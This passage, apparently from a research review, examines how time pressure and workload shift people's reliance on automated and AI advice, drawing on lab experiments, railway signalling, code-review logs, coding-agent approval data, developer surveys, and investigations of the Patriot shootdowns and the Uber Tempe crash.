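People under time pressure tend to stay close to whatever they considered first, which psychologists call anchoring. They may not have time to move away from advice they saw first, or towards advice they saw after reaching their own answer. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on each situation. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start, and people corrected wrong predictions more when they had more time. Cao and colleagues showed the advice after a first decision, and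 people accepted it more often when they had more time.

Swaroop and colleagues' results partly support this. Under time pressure, people followed bad advice more often when it came before their own answer (59%) than when it came after (44%). Without pressure, the timing made no significant difference. Pressure increased the following of bad advice by 18 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second, whereas anchoring on one's own answer would predict a decrease in the second group. A rough calculation from the reported standard errors suggests that the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. The order of advice therefore probably matters under pressure, but it is less certain that order changes the effect of pressure itself.

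The effect of time pressure probably also depends on which part of the decision is rushed. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Cao's participants usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider their first answer, while having less time to study the case beforehand had no consistent effect. In the face matching experiment, the limit applied only to studying the photographs. People had longer to think about the system's answer, but could no longer check it against the photographs. An operator who glances at a map and later receives a recommended route may be in a similar position.

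The pathologists are harder to classify. They gave their own estimates first, but they saw the AI's estimate two weeks later, together with the image, so this was probably closer to seeing the advice first.

Extra time may also do little good once people have seen the advice. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people wrote essays with access to a language model early, late, throughout or not at all. Having enough time barely improved the essays of those with early access. But when time was short, people with late access made fewer arguments than those with early access (2.6 against 3.7). In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje et al. (2026) delayed the AI's input and showed it selectively, and found that asking for a first judgement can also make people reject good advice.

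### What happens when the time limit ends

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues provides some evidence that habits from a busy period persist. They had 159 people do the alien task in four five-minute blocks, with the timers switched on in every other block. In their second block without timers, people who had begun without them worked faster than in their first and behaved much as they had under time pressure.

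This result fits the idea that operators keep habits they formed in a rush, which Patton's ship experiment did not clearly show. But people also get faster with practice, and this experiment had no group that worked without timers throughout. The result is also better evidence for lasting speed than for lasting over-reliance. Swaroop and colleagues suspected that the carry-over was hiding the effect of time pressure, so they separated the two conditions in the larger experiment.

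### Trust and confidence under a time limit

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot, and the time limit did not significantly weaken this relationship. If demand-driven reliance is common, trust should predict behaviour less well when people are short of time, so this result counts against the explanation suggested by Daly's results, in which distrust mattered less to busy people. However, Daly's participants had many aircraft to manage at once, whereas Shaw and Nave's could ignore the chatbot without neglecting anything else. Shaw and Nave also measured trust after the task, when using the chatbot may already have affected it.

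The pathologists' results fit the idea of demand-driven reliance better. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a further analysis of the same experiment, reports that they gave the AI more weight under time pressure, but their confidence in their answers was nearly identical with and without the countdown (3.63 and 3.65 out of 5). Asking them how sure they felt would not have revealed the greater reliance, although confidence in an answer differs from trust in the AI.

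### Why AI advice is harder to check than an alarm

In the older monitoring experiments, a person could check the automation by glancing at a gauge, where a fault was visible. A wrong diagnosis or a program with a subtle bug may look just like a correct one, and a language model can present both equally fluently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent language makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

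Better evidence shows that errors in AI advice can mislead experts who look straight at them. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The experiment did not vary time pressure, so a shortage of time is not needed to explain these errors.

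People may also rely on signs of quality, such as citations, instead of checking the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model's advice. When they had been wrong without advice, they adopted correct advice 34% of the time if it had no citation and 77% of the time if it had one. When they had been right without advice, the share who switched to a wrong answer was 8% without a citation and 65% with one. Answers with citations may have differed from the others in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

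Users can see in a second that a citation exists, but they have to open and read it to find out whether it supports the answer. Mastrianni and colleagues note that emergency physicians in earlier research doubted they would have time to engage with medical literature this way. Programmers have a similar problem. Only a quarter of those surveyed in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Timed experiments on programmers seem to be rare.

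The earlier worked example shows why this matters when demand shifts. The operator needed one minute to check a route and three to draw one, so over a range of workloads it was best to use the planner and check its routes. If she catches only half of the bad routes, she gains less from checking. She loses d + 2.5 points on each route she checks: 1 for engaging the planner, d for her time and an expected 1.5 for the errors she misses. She still loses 4 points on each route she accepts unread, so she should stop checking once a minute of her time is worth more than 1.5 points, instead of 3.

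If checking a route takes three minutes, as long as drawing one, checking is never her best option, because it loses her 3d + 1 points and drawing the route herself loses 3d + 0.5. She should draw every route herself until a minute is worth about 1.2 points, and accept every route unread after that. A small increase in workload could take her from doing all the work herself to checking none of it, and a manager watching for a gradual decline in checking would get no warning.

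## Observations and surveys of people at work

Most participants in these experiments had used the autonomy for less than a day, and many could only accept or reject its output. People at work may have used a system for years, and they can often give it part of a job while keeping the rest. Their managers decide how much work they get, and sometimes the autonomy adds to it. Field studies can capture these conditions, but researchers rarely control the workload, so it is harder to tell why people relied on a system more or less.

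### Railway signallers working alongside automation

On parts of the British railway, a system called Automated Route Setting (ARS) uses the timetable to set a route for each train, and decides which train goes first when some are late. A human signaller watches over it. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 signallers at four signalling centres, all with at least five years' experience of ARS. A researcher sat with each for 90 minutes in the late afternoon and noted every five seconds what the signaller was doing. Three signallers happened to be on duty for two sessions, so there were 24 sessions.

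| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and nothing else | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time, such as chatting, reading or making tea | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning, such as looking up delays | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating about current trains | 8% | 0.4–21% |

A signaller chose not to use ARS in only one session. Earlier research by the same group had found that signallers rarely turn it off completely, and generally only during extreme disruption. Yet their overall trust in ARS was neutral on average, and most considered it less competent than themselves. They all agreed that it performed well in normal running, but strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption.

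Signallers had little reason to switch off Automatic Route Setting (ARS) because they could work alongside it. Signallers who expect a poor decision can set the route themselves before ARS does, or disable ARS on one stretch of track. Interventions with the trackerball took 8 seconds on average. Turning the system off would mean setting every route by hand to avoid a few bad ones.

Balfe and colleagues count these interventions as disuse, but they are disuse only where Automatic Route Setting (ARS) would have produced a better result. Experienced signallers may often be right to think it would not have.

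Extreme disruption also shifts task demands, but its effect is the opposite of what happened to the drone operator. When services break down, signallers have more to do and ARS copes worse, so they get the least help when they most need it. If they then turn ARS off, they have to do all the routing themselves at the busiest time. The observations don't show how this happens, because none of the sessions included severe disruption. Thirteen ran entirely smoothly, and even the three with larger infrastructure problems did not have the highest levels of monitoring or intervention.

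Because traffic at a given workstation was nearly the same each time, Balfe and colleagues could compare signallers who faced similar demand. Those who intervened least reported more trust in ARS overall than those who intervened most. They were also more likely to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions, and less likely to call it unpredictable. The two groups differed on only one of six questions about reliability and competence, although competence is usually the strongest influence on trust in laboratory studies.

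Understanding should matter here because ARS does not show which route it will set next, so a signaller who cannot predict it has to act early to be safe. But the contrast with laboratory studies may also come partly from how the studies are designed. Experimenters make one version of a system less reliable than another, whereas these signallers all used the same mature system and agreed about how well it normally performed, so their answers on that question could not distinguish one group from another. Balfe and colleagues' suggestion that trust in real systems may be fundamentally different therefore goes further than their evidence.

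The sample was also small, with eight signallers in the low-intervention group and five in the high one. The researchers tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity, making 57 comparisons. About three would come out significant by chance and nine did, so some of the differences are probably real, but it is hard to know which. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a signaller who leaves ARS alone sees more of what it does unaided and may understand it better as a result.

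In this study, trust was related to intervening but not clearly to monitoring, as none of the trust questions separated the signallers who monitored most from those who monitored least. Signallers seem to have adjusted their monitoring to what they expected to happen. They sat up and followed the screens closely for about 13 seconds at a time when they thought they might have to act, and sat back for longer spells otherwise. Some interventions followed a spell of sitting back, so the signallers were still taking something in. Those with more quiet time were more likely to say that ARS was easy to understand and that they had confidence in routing decisions they were unsure about. Understanding the system could therefore lead people to check it less as well as interfere less.

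### A threshold for taking over

Task demands change more predictably during a flight. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes about 200 hours of tests, from 2021 to 2023, of a two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A pilot on board or on the ground could take control at any time. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed recordings of the flights and estimated, from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the autonomy at each moment and how much trust they had needed to let it continue. In the model used in the paper, people take over when the trust they need exceeds the trust they have.

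This "trust threshold" is the amount of trust the situation requires, unlike the mode-switching threshold in Gao and Lee's model. It was very low during taxiing, when speeds were low and mistakes were easy to correct. It rose during take-off as the aircraft gathered speed and the crew had more to monitor, and the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the autonomy. The threshold fell once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or engine failure, and was highest at landing.

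Higher demand made these test pilots more ready to take over. The drone operator became less ready because her extra work came from other aircraft. The test pilots' extra work was mostly supervising the one aircraft they were in, so it didn't draw their attention away from that aircraft.

Pilots also took over when demand was low. The autonomy accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot, and when a test had nothing to do with taxiing, pilots sometimes drove to the runway themselves to save time. Wang and colleagues represent this impatience as a rise in the threshold. The engineers watching the same taxiing saw the system performing as it should. A manager who saw only the log of disengagements could easily mistake the pilots' impatience for a loss of trust.

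A threshold can also describe the drone case. Suppose the operator's trust is 0.4, and she needs trust of 0.6 to accept a route without opening it when she has two drones, but only 0.3 when she has six. Her reliance jumps when she goes from two drones to six, although her trust stays the same. But nobody can say in advance what the threshold will be. If it can rise because of risk, workload, the feel of the aircraft or impatience, it can explain any takeover after the fact. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such models do not yet give detailed quantitative predictions.

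Their data are also a weak test of the idea. Participants gave their ratings afterward, partly by looking at when they had disengaged the autopilot, so the ratings cannot independently explain the disengagements. Only five people took part, and five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit, the company developing the system. The study is most useful as a description of how experienced people explain changes in their own reliance.

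### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software development offers much larger records of checking. Developers submit changes to a program as "pull requests", which a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product, and companies log these reviews.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They reached that goal in about ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end AI had written about 90% of them. The researchers estimate that a developer's own use of AI accounted for roughly a 1.5-fold rise. The rest came from changes that affected everyone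 at once, which may or may not have been due to AI.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because there were more developers, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The load on each reviewer therefore doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

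Percentages alone don't show how much of this came from growth. The table's numbers are approximate because they come from applying the published shares to the growth in volume.

| What a human did | Before the order, per 100 pull requests | April 2026, per 310 pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

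People commented on more pull requests in total, but the median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for close review, and the extra work went to quick approvals and to AI. Close review did not get faster. Among pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge.

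Reviewers may read code carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment, so these logs do not measure checking exactly. But reviewers are unlikely to have read twice as much code as closely as before and found less to say, particularly as the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

Reviewers did not review AI-written code less closely than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, the AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. However, how closely people reviewed code of any kind did change. Some of that change was not the reviewers' choice, since late in the period the company began to let AI review and approve some changes automatically. As with the assignment of six drones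 to one operator, management decided how much human checking the work would get.

It is harder to say whether any of this was over-reliance. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, and developers did not become more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix instead of a new feature. Lighter human review may be appropriate if AI reviewers catch most of what people would have caught. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out defects that take longer to appear or code that becomes harder to maintain.

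The study did not measure trust either. Much better coding models came out during those months, and developers may have reviewed less because they thought the code and the AI reviewers had improved. The load doubled while the number of commented reviews stayed flat, which suggests that developers lacked time, but greater trust could also have contributed.

The extra work here came from the autonomy, unlike the drone operator's extra aircraft. AI wrote more code, which left people more to review and gave them a reason to use AI for reviewing too. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that other developers have taken up AI review for the same reason. In its survey, 89% of respondents said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid. Checking comments protects them from false alarms, but not from bugs the AI reviewer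 misses.

Evidence from outside this company is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI software projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, a share that held steady from early 2024. The share for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for most of it. People who ran whole fleets of agents had the lowest review rate, below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and it fell further as they automated more. They may also read the code alone, which this measure does not count.

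### Letting coding agents act without approval

Some coding tools also record how much freedom people give them. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It asks for approval each time by default, but users can let it approve its own actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how the freedom users give it changes with experience. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, a site of notes on AI research, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 or more used it over 40% of the time.

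Anthropic describes the change as gradual and takes this as a sign that trust builds steadily, but adds that some users may just be changing a default setting that never suited them. The logs don't measure trust, so they fit other explanations equally well. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering article, acknowledges one of these: repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Someone who turns the requests off may trust the agent more, or may have noticed that they were approving requests without checking them.

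Comparing users by number of sessions also cannot separate the effect of experience from the effects of workload and of choosing to keep using the tool. The analysis, which Anthropic published in February 2026, covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These users had more experience than the others, but they also had far more requests to answer.

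Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they did so particularly on complex tasks. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the overall work and stepping in, much as the signallers did with ARS. That could be better supervision than approving every command by reflex. But automatic approval would itself raise the rate somewhat, because users who no longer receive requests have to interrupt a bad action instead of refusing it. The interruption rate also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which matter most for over-reliance.

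### What developers say about trust

Surveys can ask about trust directly, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses through the company's question-and-answer site for programmers. It asked how much people trust the output of AI tools or agents "as part of your workflow", and 14,304 people answered that question.

| When respondents trust AI output | Share |
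|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports that 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI, up from 31% a year earlier. Most of that increase is probably due to a change in the answer options. The 87% includes respondents who trust AI only for low-risk tasks and those who trust it when they can easily check its output. In Lee and See's sense, trust applies when the outcome is uncertain, so a person who accepts output only after verifying it is hardly trusting the tool.

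Year-to-year comparisons of use have a similar problem. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 47.1% of respondents to the 2025 survey used AI tools daily. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives 73% for 2026, but that is a share of people who already use AI coding assistants or agents. Our World in Data, which republishes the series, notes that the question about use also changed in 2026. It also warns that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, so respondents may not represent developers generally.

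For the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. DORA is a Google research programme that studies how organisations deliver software. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports that 24% of respondents trusted AI "a lot" or "a great deal", while 30% trusted it "a little" or "not at all". Yet 90% used it, according to TechTarget (2025), and more than 80% said it had made them more productive. Google calls this combination of wide use and limited trust a "trust paradox".

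Trust and use still go together to some extent. *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. People may use a tool more because they trust it, or may come to trust it by using it. The figures also imply that about half of daily users, or roughly a quarter of all respondents, did not say they trusted AI, although some of them probably had no firm opinion.

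A survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, drew over 1,100 responses and appears to show the drone operator's behaviour on a large scale, but its figures may exaggerate the gap between developers' distrust of AI-written code and how often they check it. Exceeds AI's *AI Developer Sentiment 2026* reports from the survey that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always check it before committing it (saving it to the project's record). Anyone who has seen AI make a mistake would probably decline to trust it "fully", and a developer who skips the check on one trivial change in fifty does not "always" check. Showing that many developers are taking a serious risk would require data on how often they skip checks, and on what kind of code.

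### Work pressure or sensible selection

Developers in these surveys may use tools they distrust because their work leaves them no choice. Some evidence supports this explanation. The company in He and colleagues' study had an explicit target, and DORA's lead told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster and that stability comes second.

But people can have good reasons to use a tool they don't much trust. If a programmer can test a function in seconds, it hardly matters that the AI gets it wrong one time in three. As in the earlier worked example, using a flawed tool and checking its output can be the best choice over a wide range of workloads. On this view, using AI without much trusting it is not a paradox, because people use it only where errors do little harm or are easy to find.

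The Stack Overflow results fit this second reading well. When asked about trust, developers most often said that it depends on easy verification. Among developers who use AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know well, where they can presumably spot mistakes, and only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. The 20% figure may make developers look more cautious than they are, since many never do that work or may lack permission to let AI do it. The signallers were also selective. They left a system they trusted moderately running and overrode it where they expected trouble.

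The surveys cannot rule out time pressure as a reason for skipped checks, because the published results do not relate trust and checking to how busy people were. A developer who skips a check because it is not worth doing gives the same answer as one who skips it for lack of time. The logs from He and colleagues are better evidence for time pressure, since they show the load rising and the share of closely reviewed code falling, but unlike the surveys, they do not measure trust.

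The two readings may also describe the same people at different workloads. A developer who trusts AI output "when I can easily verify" it may be using AI sensibly today, but verification gets harder when there is twice as much code to check. A survey taken in a quiet year would therefore be only weak evidence for the first reading, even if a survey in a busier year would confirm it.

Checking the riskiest changes first can protect a team from a surge in pull requests only if few enough of them are risky. At He and colleagues' company, every 100 pull requests before the order became about 310 later. Reviewers commented on about 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310. Suppose that a comment means a close check and that reviewers always check the riskiest changes first. If 20% of changes are risky, the number of risky changes would grow from 20 to 62, and reviewers could still check them all.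 If 30% are risky, it would grow from 30 to 93, and 28 of those would go through without a close check.

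## Accident investigations

Serious harm is rare, so field studies and company logs seldom capture it. Accident investigators work backwards from the harm, often with recordings and interviews that researchers could not get. In two well-documented cases, the operators' task had changed beforehand: US Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

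### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptor missiles. On 22 March 2003 a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system built to fight the opening of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where far fewer objects could be mistaken for a missile. When the Army first deployed Patriot in 1984, it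 told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

The task changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to intercept ballistic missiles. These arrive too fast for an operator to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war overconfident in that mode. The Army then made automatic mode the normal way to work, while cutting crews' training and experience.

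By 2003 the task had changed again. The US Defense Science Board (2005) concluded that operating Patriot largely automatically, and training operators to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days of combat, crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Crews still had to react quickly to missiles, while also distinguishing them from the many friendly aircraft.

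This change made Patriot's warnings less reliable even though the software was the same. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US units, nine of missiles and two of friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes. There were 41,000 flights, so the error rate per flight was about one in 20,000. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles, with the same number of flights and the same error rate, only 2 of 92 engagements would have been mistakes, or about 2%. A crew whose level of trust was right for a heavy attack would therefore have trusted the system too much in 2003.

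#### One minute to decide

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew did not know about.

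The Patriot crew had few other ways to check. They did not have the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of air traffic.

The Patriot crew could also have waited. The British inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real, and they had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It is therefore unclear whether they were over-relying on Patriot, especially since they did check and the checks they had could not reveal the mistake.

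The designers had more opportunity to prevent the accident. They had programmed Patriot with very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, based on the many types available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Hawley adds that operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but crews' training never included this information. He blames "undisciplined automation" (what Parasuraman and Riley called "abuse"), which left operators to handle whatever the system could not.

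#### A safeguard that did not require a check

After the Tornado incident, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone set a launcher to ready. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready status. Hawley says the officer only meant to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the system would then fire by itself. It fired within seconds. According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations, the officer had not examined the target's track before giving the order and had not been following the other available information, which included the aircraft's identification as friendly. Unlike in the Tornado case, a useful check was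 available, and the officer may have expected to have time for it after giving the order.

The accounts differ on what the system had detected. CNA reports that it mistook the F/A-18 itself for a missile. Hawley writes that radar interference had created a false track, and that when the interceptor reached the area, there was no missile and its own seeker found the F/A-18.

In either case, commanders had become wary enough of automatic firing to add a step before it, but this did not prevent the second shootdown. The step controlled when the system could fire but did not require anyone to look at the target.

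#### What the investigators inferred and recommended

Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train, but they did this after the event and could not measure what the crews had thought of Patriot at the time. The evidence shows that the Army taught crews to trust the system, but not that this trust caused them to fire. A crew that privately doubted the system might also have fired at the Tornado, because they had a minute to decide and what appeared to be a missile was heading for them.

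The investigators recommended changes to both the system and the work around it:

- The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over engagements. It also called for more reliable identification of friendly aircraft, better sharing of information between air defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft.
- Hawley recommended rethinking the operator's role and developing more expert crews.
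- The British review recommended testing each aircraft's identification equipment after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way in which it could fail.

More operator control may be hard to achieve when it is most needed. The Defense Science Board itself expected future crews to face missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would leave them less time for each decision. Hawley warns that a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who supervise too closely. CNA suggests doing some of the work before the decision to fire. In Afghanistan, better planning and surveillance reduced the number of decisions that soldiers had to make under pressure, and civilian casualties fell with no apparent harm to the missions. Narrowing Patriot's classification criteria before deployment would be a similar change, since it would take none of the crew's time during an attack.

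After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to get permission to engage a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no visible harm. In a heavier attack, disuse of the system could have been as deadly as over-reliance on it had been.

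The Army later trained crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that the training had not become much longer. Similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had much better data on the Uber crash, including video of the operator's face. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how a modified Volvo was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018 when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road ahead. The operator in the driver's seat was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the car hit and killed the pedestrian at 39 mph.

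Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each test car. It reduced this to one person after installing a tablet that made unusual events easier to log. Uber told investigators that the change allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles.

| Task | With two operators | With one operator |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the road and be ready to take over | Person in the driver's seat | Person in the driver's seat |
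| Monitor the car's path and log unusual events | Person in the passenger seat, on a laptop | Person in the driver's seat, on a tablet |
| Notice when the driver is not paying attention | Person in the passenger seat, informally | Supervisors, who rarely reviewed the camera footage |

The NTSB concluded that the tablet had simplified logging, but that the remaining operator had more to do than before and had to look away from the road to do it. However, this extra work did not distract her before the crash. She told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its data showed she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes.

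The operator had little to do for most of the trip except watch, so unlike the drone operator, she was not short of time. In laboratory studies, people had monitored automation poorly when they had other tasks, and she brought a competing task of her own. No longer having a colleague beside her may have mattered more than the added tablet, because a colleague could have seen the pedestrian or objected to the phone.

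#### What she could have seen

Nothing blocked the operator's view, and investigators who visited the site at night found that the streetlights lit the pedestrian's path well enough. They estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Over the whole trip, the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. This was clearly over-reliance, because she only had to look away from a television show to check the road.

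Uber's safety strategy relied on an attentive operator to catch what the software missed. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. The designers had added this delay to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take over. The system sounded an alert only after the delay, about 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

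Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In simulations by Volvo, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Without these protections, safety depended heavily on the operator's attention, and Uber had then cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

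#### How Uber supervised its operators

Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Uber encouraged operators to report each other, but an operator who works alone has no colleague in the car to report her. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a reward for her performance in late 2017.

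The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This too is an inference from behaviour. She may well have trusted the car after 73 trips, but a bored operator who doubted it could have looked the same on video.

By the time the NTSB published its report, Uber had gone back to two operators and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on and limited its tests to 25 mph. The NTSB considered the second operator and the live monitoring a start. It recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system. It also recommended that federal regulators require safety assessments from all companies testing such cars and evaluate whether those companies monitor their operators adequately. It asked Arizona to require a plan for dealing with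 inattentive operators before allowing tests.

### The limits of accident evidence

Investigators examine the trip that ended in a death, but nobody writes a comparable report on the other trips. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash there. On her previous lap, about 24 minutes before the crash, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and no harm resulted. That was roughly five times as long as her last glance down before the collision.

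One death in 50,000 trips is too little data to estimate the underlying risk precisely. By a standard calculation, it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one death in 9,000 trips to one in 2 million. Even an exact overall rate would not show whether removing the second operator made the trips more dangerous, because that comparison requires separate rates for cars with one operator and cars with two.

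Uber could have made a more useful comparison before the fatal crash by measuring how often drivers looked away with and without a colleague beside them. It was already reviewing some camera footage in April 2017, months before it removed the second operator, yet it recorded only the violations it found. By February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, but it could not say how often managers had checked, so the violation rate is unknown.

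The Patriot reports have a similar gap. The 18% error rate covers only engagements, so it leaves out any occasions when the system misclassified a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire. Those cases would show how well crews were checking the system's classifications.

Investigators also find it hard to know what the same operators would have done under the old demands. Sight and braking tests can show that an attentive driver could have stopped in time, but not that this operator would have been attentive with a colleague in the car. She probably would not have streamed a television show with a colleague there, but the second operator had to monitor a laptop and might have missed the pedestrian too. The British inquiry found that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, but that finding is about the software and does not show that a crew with more time would have questioned what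 was on the screen.

Most accidents also have several causes, and investigators cannot easily determine how much each one contributed. The Ministry of Defence lists eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, including faulty identification equipment. Working equipment alone would have prevented the shootdown. Knowing the outcome can make a mistake look more obvious than it was. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because he had not aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unwarranted and a clear example of hindsight bias.

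Two more recent crashes show how hard it can be to separate over-reliance from other causes. In early 2024, two Ford cars using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road hands-free, hit stationary vehicles on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The NTSB investigated both in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) and, according to WardsAuto, concluded that the drivers' over-reliance contributed to each crash. But a stopped car in the lane is a sudden hazard, not a lasting change in the driver's workload. Newsday reports that the Philadelphia driver was later charged with homicide while driving under the influence, so alcohol or drugs may help explain that driver's failure to react.

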